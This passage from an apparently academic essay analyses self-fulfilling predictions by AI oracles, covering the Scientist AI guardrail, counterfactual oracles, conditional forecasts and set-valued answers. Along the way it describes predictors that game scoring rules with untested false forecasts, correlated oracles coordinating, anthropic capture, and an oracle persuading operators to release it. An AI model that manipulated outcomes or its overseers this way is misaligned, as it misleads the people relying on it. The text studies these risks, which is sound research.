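The formal definitions favour the function, since Bengio and colleagues define the deployed predictor as a function from queries to released answers. For a given dataset, their language has one deployed answer for each pair of statement and context, and it doesn't distinguish answers by date, user or run. If last night's answer was an official release by the same system in reply to the same query, one variable covers both that answer and the current one. Setting the variable to 0.05 then sets both, and the scaffold finds both consistent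 reports without supposing that a program returns something it doesn't.

Other parts of the paper fit better with treating the answer as an event. Bengio and colleagues justify intervention by saying that deploying a prediction is an action that can affect later events. Their guardrail may also consider earlier queries, so the scaffold could release an answer last night and withhold it today, which a function of the query alone couldn't do. Their causal models must also respect the order of events in time, so a variable covering both answers would need a date before the regulator acted, perhaps when the developers finished training.

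The guardrail can give opposite results on the two readings. Suppose the harm is the bank's failure, and the chance of failure would be 0.10 if the regulator received no answer. On the event reading, releasing 0.95 today has no effect on the bank, so the log-odds of harm don't rise and the scaffold releases the figure. On the function reading, releasing it raises the chance of failure from 0.10 to 0.95, an increase of about 5.1 in log-odds. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the answer.

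Even the function reading leaves out some links between answers. Bengio and colleagues specify that the guardrail's intervention sets the answer to a single query and leaves the rule for all other queries unchanged. The regulator and the analyst have made two different queries if the regulator asked whether the bank would "become insolvent" and the analyst asks whether it will "fail", or if the regulator attached confidential accounts as context. The predictor might give almost the same number to both, but intervening on one does not change the other, so the result is 0.32 again. Schwarz's question about whether a function's outputs on other problems stay fixed therefore arises in practice when the other problem is the same question in different words.

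A separate difficulty arises if the regulator ran Q directly, without the scaffold, because the copy's figure was then never a deployed answer. The causal model can still include an ordinary statement that the regulator's screen showed 0.32, but today's release didn't cause that figure. Both figures come from the same weights, and an intervention on the release cuts the link between the release and those weights.

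The rule that interventions must leave the past unchanged doesn't settle whether an intervention changes an answer that a copy of the predictor gave yesterday. That depends on the causal model. The rule may not cover events after the developers collected the training data, and nobody can copy a trained predictor before those data exist, so the copy's answer may count as part of the future.

| Source of the other answer | Set today's release | Set the answer to the query | Suppose Q computes something else |
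|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier release, same query | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Earlier release, reworded query | Missed | Missed | Depends on how far the supposition extends |
| Unreleased run of the same predictor | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Similar predictor from another developer | Missed | Missed | Unclear |

For their safety theorem, Bengio and colleagues use a broader intervention that sets the answers to every query at once. They compare the resulting harm with the harm from a system that never answers. The intervention covers reworded queries but leaves out unreleased runs and other developers' predictors. They state their guarantee for a single predictor and leave interactions between several predictors to later work.

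If the people who write the scaffold know about the copy, they can avoid the problem with an ordinary query. For each candidate figure q, the scaffold queries Q for the probability of failure given that the copy returned q, then looks for figures that equal Q's reply. It finds 0.05 and 0.95. This method works only if the writers have a list of the other runs that matter.

### What the prior says about the predictor

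Bengio and colleagues could reply that Q still has a unique target, because the prior and the data fix one posterior however many copies of Q there are. The arithmetic supports this. If w is the probability, given the data, that the copy answered 0.5 or more, then the posterior probability of failure is 0.05 + 0.9w, which is a single number for each w.

But w is a probability about what the predictor computes. The data can't supply it directly, because the developers collected them before the predictor existed. Records of earlier predictors' answers may help, but if those systems faced regulators of this kind, they too could have settled on either answer, so their records may not show what this one computes. At least part of w therefore has to come from the prior.

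Most values of w are inconsistent with the posterior they produce. If the copy returned the exact posterior, it answered high when 0.05 + 0.9w is at least 0.5, that is, when w is at least 0.5. The correct w would be 1 if the copy answered high and 0 if it didn't, so only w = 0 and w = 1 are consistent. With w = 0.3, the posterior is still unique, but it relies on a 30 percent chance that the copy answered high, which a posterior of 0.32 rules out.

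A neutral prior doesn't solve this. Suppose the prior treats every figure from 0 to 1 as an equally likely answer from the copy. Then w is 0.5 and the posterior is 0.5. If the copy returned 0.5, the regulator would restrict the bank, and the true chance of failure would be 0.95. If the regulator's threshold were 0.6 instead, the same prior would give w = 0.4 and a posterior of 0.41, and the regulator would not restrict the bank. Even with a neutral prior, whether the bank is likely to fail depends on where the regulator set the threshold.

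*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies an idealised predictor that has to be right about itself. It averages over all the programs that could be producing its observations, giving more weight to shorter ones. Some of these programs describe worlds that contain the predictor, so they need access to its predictions. The paper provides this through an oracle that answers questions such as "is the predictor's probability for this event above 0.5?" This is circular, because the oracle's answers depend on the predictor, the predictor's forecasts depend on the programs, and the programs' outputs depend on the oracle. The paper proves that for every prior of the required kind, some oracle makes all three consistent. It also proves that the resulting predictor's forecasts approach the true probabilities in any world that one of the programs describes.

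The proof must cover worlds built to contradict the predictor, such as a version of the reversed bank that fails with probability 0.1 if the oracle answers yes and 0.9 if it answers no. When the predictor's probability is exactly 0.5, the oracle may answer at random. If it returns yes half the time, the bank's chance of failure is 0.5, matching the prediction. A real copy wouldn't allow this, because it would display 0.5 every time and the regulator would respond the same way each time.

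The paper notes that it is unclear whether a given prior allows only one such predictor. A simplified calculation shows how it could allow two. Suppose the prior gives 0.99 to a program that works like the copied bank, and 0.01 to programs that give failure an average probability of 0.5. If the oracle's answer is that the predictor's probability is above 0.5, the average probability of failure is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.9455, so the answer is right. If the oracle's answer is that the probability is below 0.5, the average is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0545, so that answer is also right. Both predictors are correct Bayesian averages over the same prior.

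The posterior is unique if the copy's answer is treated as an ordinary unknown with its own prior probability, but it can then be wrong about what the predictor computes. If the posterior must also be right about that, there may be more than one.

### Predictors that resemble one another

Two predictors can give related answers without being copies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes two ways this happens: developers may build several AIs from the same base model, or separate systems may arrive at similar solutions to the same task. It also proves that, under a prior favouring short programs, there is always some expected similarity between an agent and its surroundings, because a world whose agents run related programs has a shorter description. The Scientist AI's prior also favours theories with short descriptions, so its posterior might well link its answers to those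 of other predictors.

Two different answers can both be consistent even if the link between the predictor's computation and the outcome isn't strong. Suppose the regulator consulted another developer's predictor. With probability r, its answer falls on the same side of 0.5 as ours because the two systems resemble each other. Otherwise, it has a 0.3 chance of answering high regardless of what ours does, which makes the chance of failure 0.32. If r is one half and our predictor's answer is low, the chance of failure is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.185. If our predictor's answer is high, the chance is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.635. Both figures are consistent reports, because the first is below 0.5 and the second is above it. A consistent high answer exists unless r falls below two sevenths, or about 0.29.

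It is less clear how to reason about resemblance than about copying. Functional decision theory covers copies and accurate models of a procedure, but a predictor that agrees with ours half the time is neither. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that people who resemble one another, such as voters in a large election, should each reason causally. That would settle how to act, but a forecaster who knows how often the two predictors agree will still be more accurate if they use that information.

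Hubinger and colleagues worry about such links because they undermine ways of isolating a predictor. Even if nobody reads its answer, another system might work out what the answer would have been, and people might act on that. Asking only about the past doesn't fully solve the problem either. If a model is asked about an imagined past in which it doesn't exist but similarly trained models do, it could reason that they will answer as it does, and pick an answer that would come true if they all gave it. Stuart Armstrong, who has studied designs for safe oracles, has also warned that oracles with correlated answers could in effect coordinate. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that developers will probably have to ask about worlds that contain no powerful AI. That restriction doesn't suit an analyst who wants to know about a bank in a world full of predictors, though it might suit someone who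 wants a research paper from an imagined past.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe an extreme case. Developers often feed a model's output back to it as the start of a text to continue. If the model concludes that it wrote the text, it may try to predict what it will write next, and then every continuation is a correct prediction. The researchers expect even developers who are unconcerned with safety to fix this, because a model that behaves this way is useless.

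### Predictors inside simulations

Neal thinks that predicting a human choice almost perfectly would require simulating the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as some theories of mind imply, the person choosing can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Her choice might then determine what goes into the opaque box, so she should take only that box even under causal decision theory.

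For a predictor, the simulation is another run of the same file, and no theory of consciousness is needed. Q has no memory of earlier queries, so if the query contains no date, last night's run and today's receive the same input. Suppose the predictor gives each run a probability of one half of being the current one, and keeps its probability of 0.3 for the other run's output. Intervening on the current run's output now seems to have some effect, and the arithmetic is the same as for the other developer's predictor, with 0.185 and 0.635 as the consistent reports. Both are inaccurate here, because exact copies always agree and the true chances are 0.05 and 0.95. A causal reasoner that is uncertain which run it is can find the second answer, but it still has to correct the 0.3.

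A predictor might also assign some probability to its training data coming from a simulation. A future AI could run many simulations of the predictor, and if the predictor assigns high probability to being in one of them, it has to predict what that AI will do next. The AI could then influence the predictor's answers in the real world, a danger Hubinger and colleagues call anthropic capture. Paul Christiano made a similar argument in 2016 about the universal prior, which includes every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. He suggested that some simple explanations might contain intelligent beings who try to influence whoever relies on the prior.

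Whether this can happen depends on how the predictor models the source of its data. Hubinger and colleagues compare a model that predicts what particular physical instruments will record with one that treats the source of its data as unknown. Only the second has to account for simulated instruments. Hubinger and colleagues don't think careful wording of queries can fix the problem, because whatever a query describes could also happen in a simulation.

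Bengio and colleagues exclude causal models in which a deployed answer helped to cause the training data. This doesn't exclude a simulator who foresaw what the predictor would compute and arranged the data accordingly, because the data's causes needn't include a deployed answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that a broad prior would give little weight to mechanisms that could support a complicated harmful plan. But their safety theorem measures danger relative to the posterior, so it wouldn't reveal a mistaken belief in simulators within the posterior itself.

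### How common such dependence is

Many philosophers doubt that Newcomb's problem ever occurs. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed, who calls the problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face, even though he defends evidential theory. José Luis Bermúdez has challenged anyone who takes it seriously to describe a case in full and explain how the chooser could have the necessary probabilities. Schwarz writes that this kind of situation "practically never arises in worlds like ours".

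Neal replies that the forecaster needs very little skill. With the usual prizes, taking one box is better under evidential theory once the forecaster is right more than 50.05 percent of the time, and Neal argues that a forecaster could be accurate enough by using ordinary statistical patterns in people's choices. Bermúdez's challenge is even easier to answer for software, because identical weights, an identical query and no randomness are enough to explain why the analyst's predictor agrees with the regulator's.

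A more ordinary case involves no secret copy. Suppose ten thousand depositors privately ask the same predictor whether their bank will fail, and each withdraws her savings if the answer is 0.5 or higher. The chance of failure is 0.05 plus 0.9 times the share of depositors who receive an answer that high, so one answer changes the chance by only 0.00009. If the predictor treats each release as a separate event and estimates that 30 percent of depositors will receive an answer of 0.5 or higher, it gives each of them the answer 0.32. Then nobody withdraws, and the chance of failure is 0.05. If it instead estimated 60 percent, it would give all of them the answer 0.59 and cause a bank run.

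The guardrail would miss that run if it were applied to each release separately, since one answer changes the log-odds of failure by only about 0.0004. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that releases that pass the test individually could have a larger effect together, and they require a separate check on the whole sequence. The function reading would also reveal the problem if all the depositors used the same words, but ten thousand people are unlikely to do so.

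Most questions should cause little trouble. What a predictor computes doesn't affect tomorrow's rain or how a drug affects a patient's liver. Where earlier answers do matter, the scaffold can often look them up. Once the analyst knows that the regulator's copy answered 0.32, the correct report is 0.05 under all three decision theories. Copies also diverge when users supply different documents or when the software samples its answers at random.

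Even a copy the predictor doesn't know about usually does little harm if people react weakly to its answer. Suppose a bank's chance of failure is 0.2 plus a tenth of the figure the copy gave. A predictor that expects the copy to have said 0.5 will report 0.25. The copy will have said 0.25 too, so the true chance is 0.225 and the predictor is off by 0.025. Only one report, about 0.222, would be accurate if both gave it, so the predictor doesn't have several consistent answers to choose from. Serious errors require both a link the predictor doesn't know about and people who react strongly to small differences in the answer. They are most likely where many people use the same system and act at about the same threshold, as depositors might in a banking panic.

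## Questions whose true answer does not depend on the report

When depositors share a predictor, the chance of a bank run depends on what the predictor tells them. One way to avoid this is to ask about something the answer can't change, such as what would happen if nobody read the answer, or if the regulator took a particular step.

### Answers that nobody reads

Suppose a health ministry asks an oracle how likely a new virus is to cause an epidemic this winter. The chance is 0.8 if nobody gets a warning. If officials read a figure of 0.5 or higher, they start a vaccination campaign and the chance falls to 0.2. As with the reversed bank, no figure is right once officials have read it. An oracle graded on every answer would do best by reporting either 0.5, which would make the true chance 0.2, or just below 0.5, which would leave it at 0.8.

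Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design they call the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle has written its answer, a random device erases it with some small probability. Nobody ever reads an erased answer, but an automated system waits to see what happens and scores it. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

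R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule.

If the erasure rate is 1 percent and the penalty is squared error, the expected reward for reporting q is −0.01 × (0.16 + (q − 0.8)²). The best report is therefore 0.8, the chance of an epidemic given erasure. The officials' reaction doesn't affect the expected reward, because the reward is zero whenever they read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke had a much worse case in mind, a superintelligent oracle that could write a message persuading its operators to release it. The oracle would gain nothing from that message, as long as it couldn't manipulate the automated scoring.

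Despite its name, the design needs no logical counterfactual. An erasure happens about once in every 100 questions, so the chance of an epidemic given erasure is an ordinary conditional probability, and past erasures provide data on it. The device acts at random, so an erasure is not evidence about the virus, and conditioning on it gives the same result as causing it. This would not hold if officials instead erased the answers that looked harmless. Wei Dai (2019) describes the design most plainly in the title of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, where the training episodes are the erased ones.

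A pure predictor doesn't need the reward. Armstrong's follow-up post *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) explains that a system that only predicts the next item in a series can do the same job. Its input includes a special message whenever an erasure has happened, and users ask what it would predict after that message, which it conditions on like any other fact.

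### The price of erasure

At a 1 percent erasure rate, the ministry has to ask about 100 questions for each one the oracle learns from, so a network that needs 5,000 scored answers would take about 500,000 questions to train. When the device erases a warning, the chance of an epidemic is 0.8 instead of 0.2, which adds about six epidemics for every 1,000 warnings the oracle produces. Erasing one answer in ten would make learning ten times faster and cause ten times as many extra epidemics.

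The automated system must also be able to check the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning. The ministry would then never lose a real warning. But it would have no real erasures to check the answers against, so the figure of 0.8 would be only as accurate as the model.

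Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction was erased before anyone read it, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people read the prediction, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6, and only a public prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on public ones. Even a network that perfectly predicted profits after erasure would have a mean squared error of about 19 on public predictions, because it would underestimate every profitable company.

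### What the unread answer is good for

The ministry needs the figure of 0.8 to decide whether to act. Suppose an epidemic would cost $1,000 million and a vaccination campaign costs $300 million. If vaccination lowers the chance of an epidemic from 0.8 to 0.2, it saves an expected $600 million, twice its cost. If officials had reacted gradually, a figure near 0.5 might have been self-consistent, but it would have mixed the danger of the virus with the effect of the ministry's own response. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want its predictions to prevent themselves from coming true.

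The figure of 0.8 also misleads anyone planning for the winter that follows the warning. A hospital manager deciding how many extra nurses to hire needs 0.2, and an insurer who relied on 0.8 would charge about four times too much. Over 100 such winters, the public would hear forecasts that imply 80 epidemics and see about 20. If officials concluded that the forecasts were exaggerated and stopped responding to them, the chance of an epidemic would return to 0.8.

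An answer that is correct if no one reads it can also do harm when people do. Erasure removes the oracle's reward for starting a bank run, but depositors can still react to the figure.

Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world once someone has read it. I think the best response is to release the figure with its condition. "80 percent if nobody acts on this forecast" is still true after officials have read it. His objection does hold against anyone who presents 80 percent as the chance of an epidemic this winter, so the hospital manager still lacks the number she needs.

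### Deleted, or never built

Bengio and colleagues suggested similar questions in their 2025 proposal for the Scientist AI. A user would ask how likely an event is, assuming that the system's output is immediately deleted or that the system doesn't exist. The assumption may be false, but it must not contradict the training data. If it does, the conditional probability is undefined and training can't penalise any answer. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden agent could then choose answers that influence events. They would also have a second instance of the system judge, without changing the answer, whether showing it to people could do harm.

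Deletion and non-existence are very different assumptions. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that in a world without the oracle, people who wanted an answer would have a reason to build another one. Assuming that nobody can build any oracle would avoid this, but forecasts for a world so unlike ours would often be useless. Developers also can't train for it by random selection, because no real question is ever resolved in such a world.

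Rubi and Johannes also consider imagining that a simpler oracle, one that gives fixed probabilities, replaces the predictor. The answer to the ministry's question would then depend on what the simpler oracle reports. If it always reported 0.3, officials would do nothing and the chance of an epidemic would be 0.8. If it always reported 0.6, they would vaccinate and the chance would be 0.2.

A related criticism of the 2025 proposal is that a predictor will be less accurate if it ignores its own existence. People use its predictions, which has effects. It also takes electricity, chips and scientists' time that would otherwise go to other things, and this could affect the economy and even the weather.

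The second part of this criticism applies to non-existence but barely to deletion. If the answer is deleted, the machine still runs and the scientists still work, so the imagined world differs from ours only in that nobody reads one number. The first part is the hospital manager's problem again, and deletion doesn't solve it. In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the scaffold instead looks for a figure that is still accurate after its release.

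### When the answer gets out anyway

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, the ministry must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this, and its best answer would then depend on the effect of officials reading the second oracle's reply. Rubi and Johannes expect that operators will want answers to all their questions and will ask again, perhaps in different words.

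Suppose the ministry always consults two identical oracles, erases each answer independently with a chance of 1 percent, and vaccinates if it reads a warning from either. If both answer 0.8, then after the first answer's erasure, officials will almost certainly still read the second. The chance of an epidemic given that erasure is

0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206.

But if both oracles answer 0.206, nobody gets a warning and the chance is 0.8. Identical oracles with the same information must give the same answer, and no shared answer is right. With a self-fulfilling forecast, such as the one about the original bank, the oracles could settle on either a low or a high figure.

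Rubi and Johannes describe the same effect with two companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if its own answer were hidden and the other's were public, so together they search for a self-consistent forecast. A single random draw that erased both answers at once would prevent this, but the competing companies would have to agree to share it.

Some questions have the same best answer whether or not people hear it, so they don't need erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke call these "top answer preserving". Suppose the ministry asks which region is most at risk, and without a warning the chance of an epidemic is 0.8 in the north and 0.6 in the south. If the ministry responds with a national campaign that cuts both chances by three quarters, the north is still most at risk, at 0.2 compared with 0.15. If it protects only the region the oracle names, naming the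 north leaves the south more at risk than the north.

### Forecasts for each action

The ministry could instead ask how likely an epidemic is if it vaccinates, and how likely if it doesn't. The answers are 0.2 and 0.8, and they stay correct after officials have read them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* calls an outcome forecast-invariant, given an action, if the forecast makes no further difference to it once we know the action. With F for the forecast, A for the action and Y for the outcome, the condition is

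P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

The paper illustrates this with a simplified model of Covid-19 policy. Many people will be infected if the government doesn't impose social distancing, and few will be if it does. If the government acts on a single forecast and imposes distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, every forecast is wrong. If it instead asks for a forecast for each policy, the correct probabilities of many infections are 1 without distancing and 0 with it. The government then chooses distancing because that probability is lower, and both forecasts remain correct.

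These forecasts also separate the risk of an epidemic with vaccination from the risk without it, which an unread answer can mix. In the epidemic example, the unread answer equals the forecast without vaccination only because the ministry never vaccinates without a warning. If it would vaccinate half the time without one, the unread answer would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The separate forecasts would still be 0.8 without vaccination and 0.2 with it, so the ministry could still see that vaccination is worth the money.

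The method works when the forecast influences the outcome only through the action. *Conditional Forecasts* proves that if all we know is a diagram of what may cause what, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the action blocks every path from forecast to outcome. Suppose families who read the forecast of 0.8 without vaccination keep their children at home, which lowers that chance to 0.6. The forecast is then wrong. The ministry could also condition its forecasts on how cautious families are, but with two policies and three levels of caution it would need six forecasts.

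The predictor must also treat the action as set from outside. If governments vaccinate mainly in dangerous winters, historical records could make vaccination look harmful, just as the waterworks log made warnings look dangerous. The main results in *Conditional Forecasts* assume that no hidden common cause links the action to the outcome.

### Swaying the choice

Conditional forecasts can still influence which action people take. Hudson gives the example of intensive care patients who have a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. If the predictor reports both figures honestly, the hospital provides the care, and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the predictor instead reports a 95 percent chance of death with extra care, the hospital withholds it, and the accurate 90 percent forecast has an expected squared error of only 0.9 × 0.1 =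 0.09. Far more patients die, but the predictor scores better because the false forecast is never tested.

Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result covers this kind of manipulation, and *Conditional Forecasts* adds a broader result. If we know nothing about how people turn forecasts into actions, standard scoring rules such as squared error can't guarantee honest forecasts, even for the action people take. People might pick the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are honest, and a forecaster could then score better by misreporting its forecasts for both actions.

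Random choice restores the incentive to be honest. Suppose the hospital follows the forecasts 99 percent of the time, does the opposite 1 percent of the time, and divides the predictor's error by the probability of the chosen action. The probabilities cancel, so the expected penalty is the sum of the errors for both actions. Honest forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, whichever action they favour. The false claim about extra care raises it to 0.81. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that the predictor's expected payoff is then the same as if each action had a separate market that didn't affect any decision.

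Like erasure, this method requires the supposed event to sometimes happen, and someone is harmed when it does. The hospital would have to deny care to one patient in 100 who would probably survive with it. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that rare actions require a lot of training data. His own remedy, competition between predictors, avoids the random choice.

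One of the two other remedies in *Conditional Forecasts* is to reward the forecaster for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. This can work if the bonus is smaller than the difference in value between the actions. But it seems a poor remedy for a pure predictor, because it rewards the system for bringing about certain outcomes, and a pure predictor is meant to have no preference about outcomes.

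The other method is to estimate, from many similar cases, how far the forecasts were from the true chances, and grade the predictor on that gap alone. Predictable deaths would then no longer improve its score. But the honest and dishonest predictors in the hospital would get the same score, because both are right about the action the hospital takes, so the lie would not be penalised.

A predictor trained only to match the posterior on a fixed dataset has no such reward, but it could still be wrong about an action that nobody takes.

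### What a copy has already computed

Erasing a predictor's report doesn't undo what a copy of the predictor has computed. In the case where the regulator had already acted on a copy's answer, the analyst kept her own report secret, so erasing it would have changed nothing. More generally, Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle predicting a world in which its answer has no direct effect can still take into account what that answer implies about other things in that world.

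A forecast conditional on the regulator's action can do better. The bank's chance of failure is 0.95 if the regulator restricted its borrowing and 0.05 if not. These figures hold whatever the predictor and its copy computed, because the copy's answer affects the bank only through the restriction. An analyst who can find out what the regulator did can use the matching figure, but one who can't still has two self-consistent answers.

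## Rules fixed in advance for picking among consistent answers

The hospital manager wants to know how likely an epidemic is after the public has heard the warning. To tell her, a predictor has to account for its own influence, and several probabilities may then be self-consistent. In two designs from 2026, people write a rule for choosing among them before any query arrives. In the Scientist AI, the scaffold applies the rule and releases a single number. Heitzig's oracle instead reports a set of probabilities determined by a mathematical definition.

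### How the scaffold searches

Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold look for a figure q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(deployed answer = q)).

In other words, Q must still give the probability q under the assumption that the scaffold releases q. If answers have two decimal places, the scaffold can query Q 99 times, once for each figure from 0.01 to 0.99, and keep each figure that Q returns unchanged. For the original bank, it keeps 0.05 and 0.95.

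If no figure matches, the scaffold can release the one with the smallest gap between the figure and Q's reply. This rule is based only on accuracy, but it can determine whether the reversed bank is rescued. The bank has a 0.9 chance of failing unless a report of 0.5 or more prompts a rescue, which lowers the chance to 0.1. A report of 0.50 misses by 0.40 and a report of 0.49 misses by 0.41, so the scaffold releases 0.50 and the regulator rescues the bank. If the regulator acted only at 0.6 or above, the smallest gap would be 0.31, at a report of 0.59. The scaffold would release 0.59, the regulator would do nothing, and the bank would probably fail.

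The guardrail would not block the 0.59, because the bank's chance of failure is 0.9 whether or not the scaffold releases that number. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the safe option, and say that cases where doing so is risky need a separate analysis.

### Criteria that people can audit

When several answers are consistent, Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose by explicit, audited criteria. This also applies to every other choice made outside Q, including whether to release anything. They allow criteria such as the training loss, calibration on the fixed dataset, the size of the gap just described, results on a fixed set of tests, and Q's own estimates of harm. For example, the scaffold may prefer the consistent answer that makes a specified harm less likely.

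For the bank, only the last of these helps to choose between 0.05 and 0.95. Both answers have a gap of zero. The training loss, calibration and test results don't distinguish them either, because they measure the predictor, and the same predictor produced both. If the designers have specified the bank's failure as the harm, the scaffold releases 0.05.

The guardrail alone would do worse, because it checks a figure the scaffold has already selected. If another criterion selected 0.95, the guardrail would block it and the scaffold would release nothing. The bank's chance of failure would then be 0.10, although an accurate report of 0.05 would have halved it.

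People have to specify the harm, but they can do so in ordinary language, and Q can assign a probability to each reading of their words. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of harm a very difficult normative question, and say that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. But once the scaffold also uses the definition to choose among consistent answers, it affects which accurate forecast people hear. Suppose a startup sells software for spying on journalists, and announcing either a low or a high chance of success would be self-fulfilling. The scaffold would announce the high figure if its designer counted investors' losses as the harm, and the low one if the designer counted the spying.

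### An explicit goal

A rule that prefers less harm is a goal by Fornasiere and colleagues' definition, because it breaks a symmetry between outcomes. They add that holding a goal requires a choice between it and plausible alternatives, such as its negation. Someone could negate the scaffold's rule by changing one line of code, so that it preferred the answer with more harm, and the search for consistent answers would run as before. Like an agent following Demski's FixDT, the scaffold and Q together adopt the self-consistent answer with the best results.

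Bengio and colleagues say that the system as a whole may be agentic even if Q is not, and that any agency should be explicit. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise places the agency in a scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that you can turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal.

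How much control the rule gives the scaffold depends on how often it has a choice. Picking between two forecasts for one bank gives it little control, since a coin toss would pick the same one half the time. The marker on a number line gives it more, because it has a choice before every move, and any probability it announces for a move to the right is accurate if it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If the designers define the harm as the marker ending up less than 50 steps to the right after 100 moves, the scaffold announces 0.75 every time, and the marker ends up 50 steps to the right on average. If the scaffold always announced 0.5, its forecasts would also be accurate, but the marker would get that far less than three times in ten million.

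Searching for answers with low estimated harm also tends to find answers whose harm Q underestimates. In the same interview, Bengio warned that a clever policy could find proposals for which the guardrail's answer is wrong. Suppose Q badly underestimates the harm from one candidate answer in a hundred. A scaffold that compares three candidates has about a 3 percent chance of including such an answer. One that compares 300 has about a 95 percent chance, and it will tend to prefer that answer. Bengio's remedy is for the system to estimate how far it can trust each of its answers and to reject questions whose answers it can't trust. A short list of consistent answers also limits the problem.

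### Committing to as little as possible

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the system could instead ignore consequences and pick the answer that "commits the least about the future". They give no formula, but one natural choice is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a yes-or-no event is highest at a probability of 0.5, so the rule would select the consistent answer closest to 0.5.

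The bank's two answers, 0.05 and 0.95, are equally close to 0.5, so this rule doesn't separate them. If the bank were safer, with a 0.02 chance of failure when depositors stay calm, the rule would select 0.95 because its entropy is 0.29 bits, compared with 0.14 bits for 0.02. That forecast would start a run. Depositors at the soundest banks would therefore be the most likely to receive a forecast that leads to their ruin.

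Measuring uncertainty about the future more broadly doesn't fix this. Suppose that if the bank fails, any of four rivals is equally likely to take over its customers. This adds 2 bits of uncertainty whenever the bank fails, so the future has about 2.19 bits of entropy after a report of 0.95 and 0.39 after a report of 0.05. The rule again selects the bank run, because it leaves the future more uncertain. If we instead divided the bank's survival into four equally likely cases and left failure as one, the rule would select 0.05. A designer's choice of which details to count can therefore determine whether the bank is likely to fail, even if the designer never mentions a preference about banks.

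### Answering with a set

Heitzig has the oracle report a set C of probabilities, to remove its discretion over single figures. The reaction function now takes a set, so f(C) is the chance of the event once people have heard C. If the oracle reports the empty set, it gives no figure, and the chance is the baseline a = f(∅).

He then collects the reactions to every subset of C, including the empty set and C itself:

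F(C) = {f(D) : D is a subset of C}.

The oracle may report C only if F(C) = C. The chance that results from announcing C is then always in C, because C is a subset of itself. The baseline is also always in C, so the answer is never empty. Finally, every figure in C is the chance that would follow from announcing some part of C. Without this last condition, the oracle could always report every probability from 0 to 1 and never be wrong.

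Several sets may qualify, so Heitzig takes the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that there is one. It applies because a larger set has more subsets, so if C is contained in C′, then F(C) is contained in F(C′). The proof is short:

1. Let L be the set of figures that belong to every C for which F(C) is contained in C. There is at least one such C, the set of all probabilities.
2. L is contained in each such C, so F(L) is contained in F(C), and therefore in C. Since this is true of every such C, F(L) is contained in L.
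3. Applying F to both sides shows that F(F(L)) is contained in F(L). So F(L) is itself one of the sets in step 1, and L is contained in it.
4. Therefore F(L) = L. Any other set that equals its own reactions is also one of the sets in step 1, so it contains L.

The proof doesn't require f to be continuous, so it covers cases where no single figure is self-consistent. Suppose the reversed bank's regulator acts when the highest figure in the announced set is 0.5 or more. With no announcement, the chance of failure is 0.9. Announcing 0.9 makes it 0.1, and announcing 0.1 makes it 0.9. If the oracle announces both, the regulator rescues the bank and the chance becomes 0.1. That figure is already in the set, so the oracle reports {0.1, 0.9}. If nobody reacts to the oracle, the smallest set contains only the ordinary probability.

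### The startup

Heitzig applies this rule to the founder who asked about her startup. After a single figure p, the chance of success is

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1),

which equals p at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. A wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back towards 0.4. If the set runs from its lowest to its highest figure with midpoint m and width w, the chance is

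f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The baseline is also 0.4. To build the smallest set, the oracle starts with the empty set and keeps adding the reactions to every subset of the figures it has so far. The empty set gives 0.40, and announcing 0.40 gives 0.31. Announcing 0.31 alone gives 0.23, and announcing 0.31 and 0.40 together gives 0.27. As this continues, the figures fill the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, with separate points scattered between that range and 0.40.

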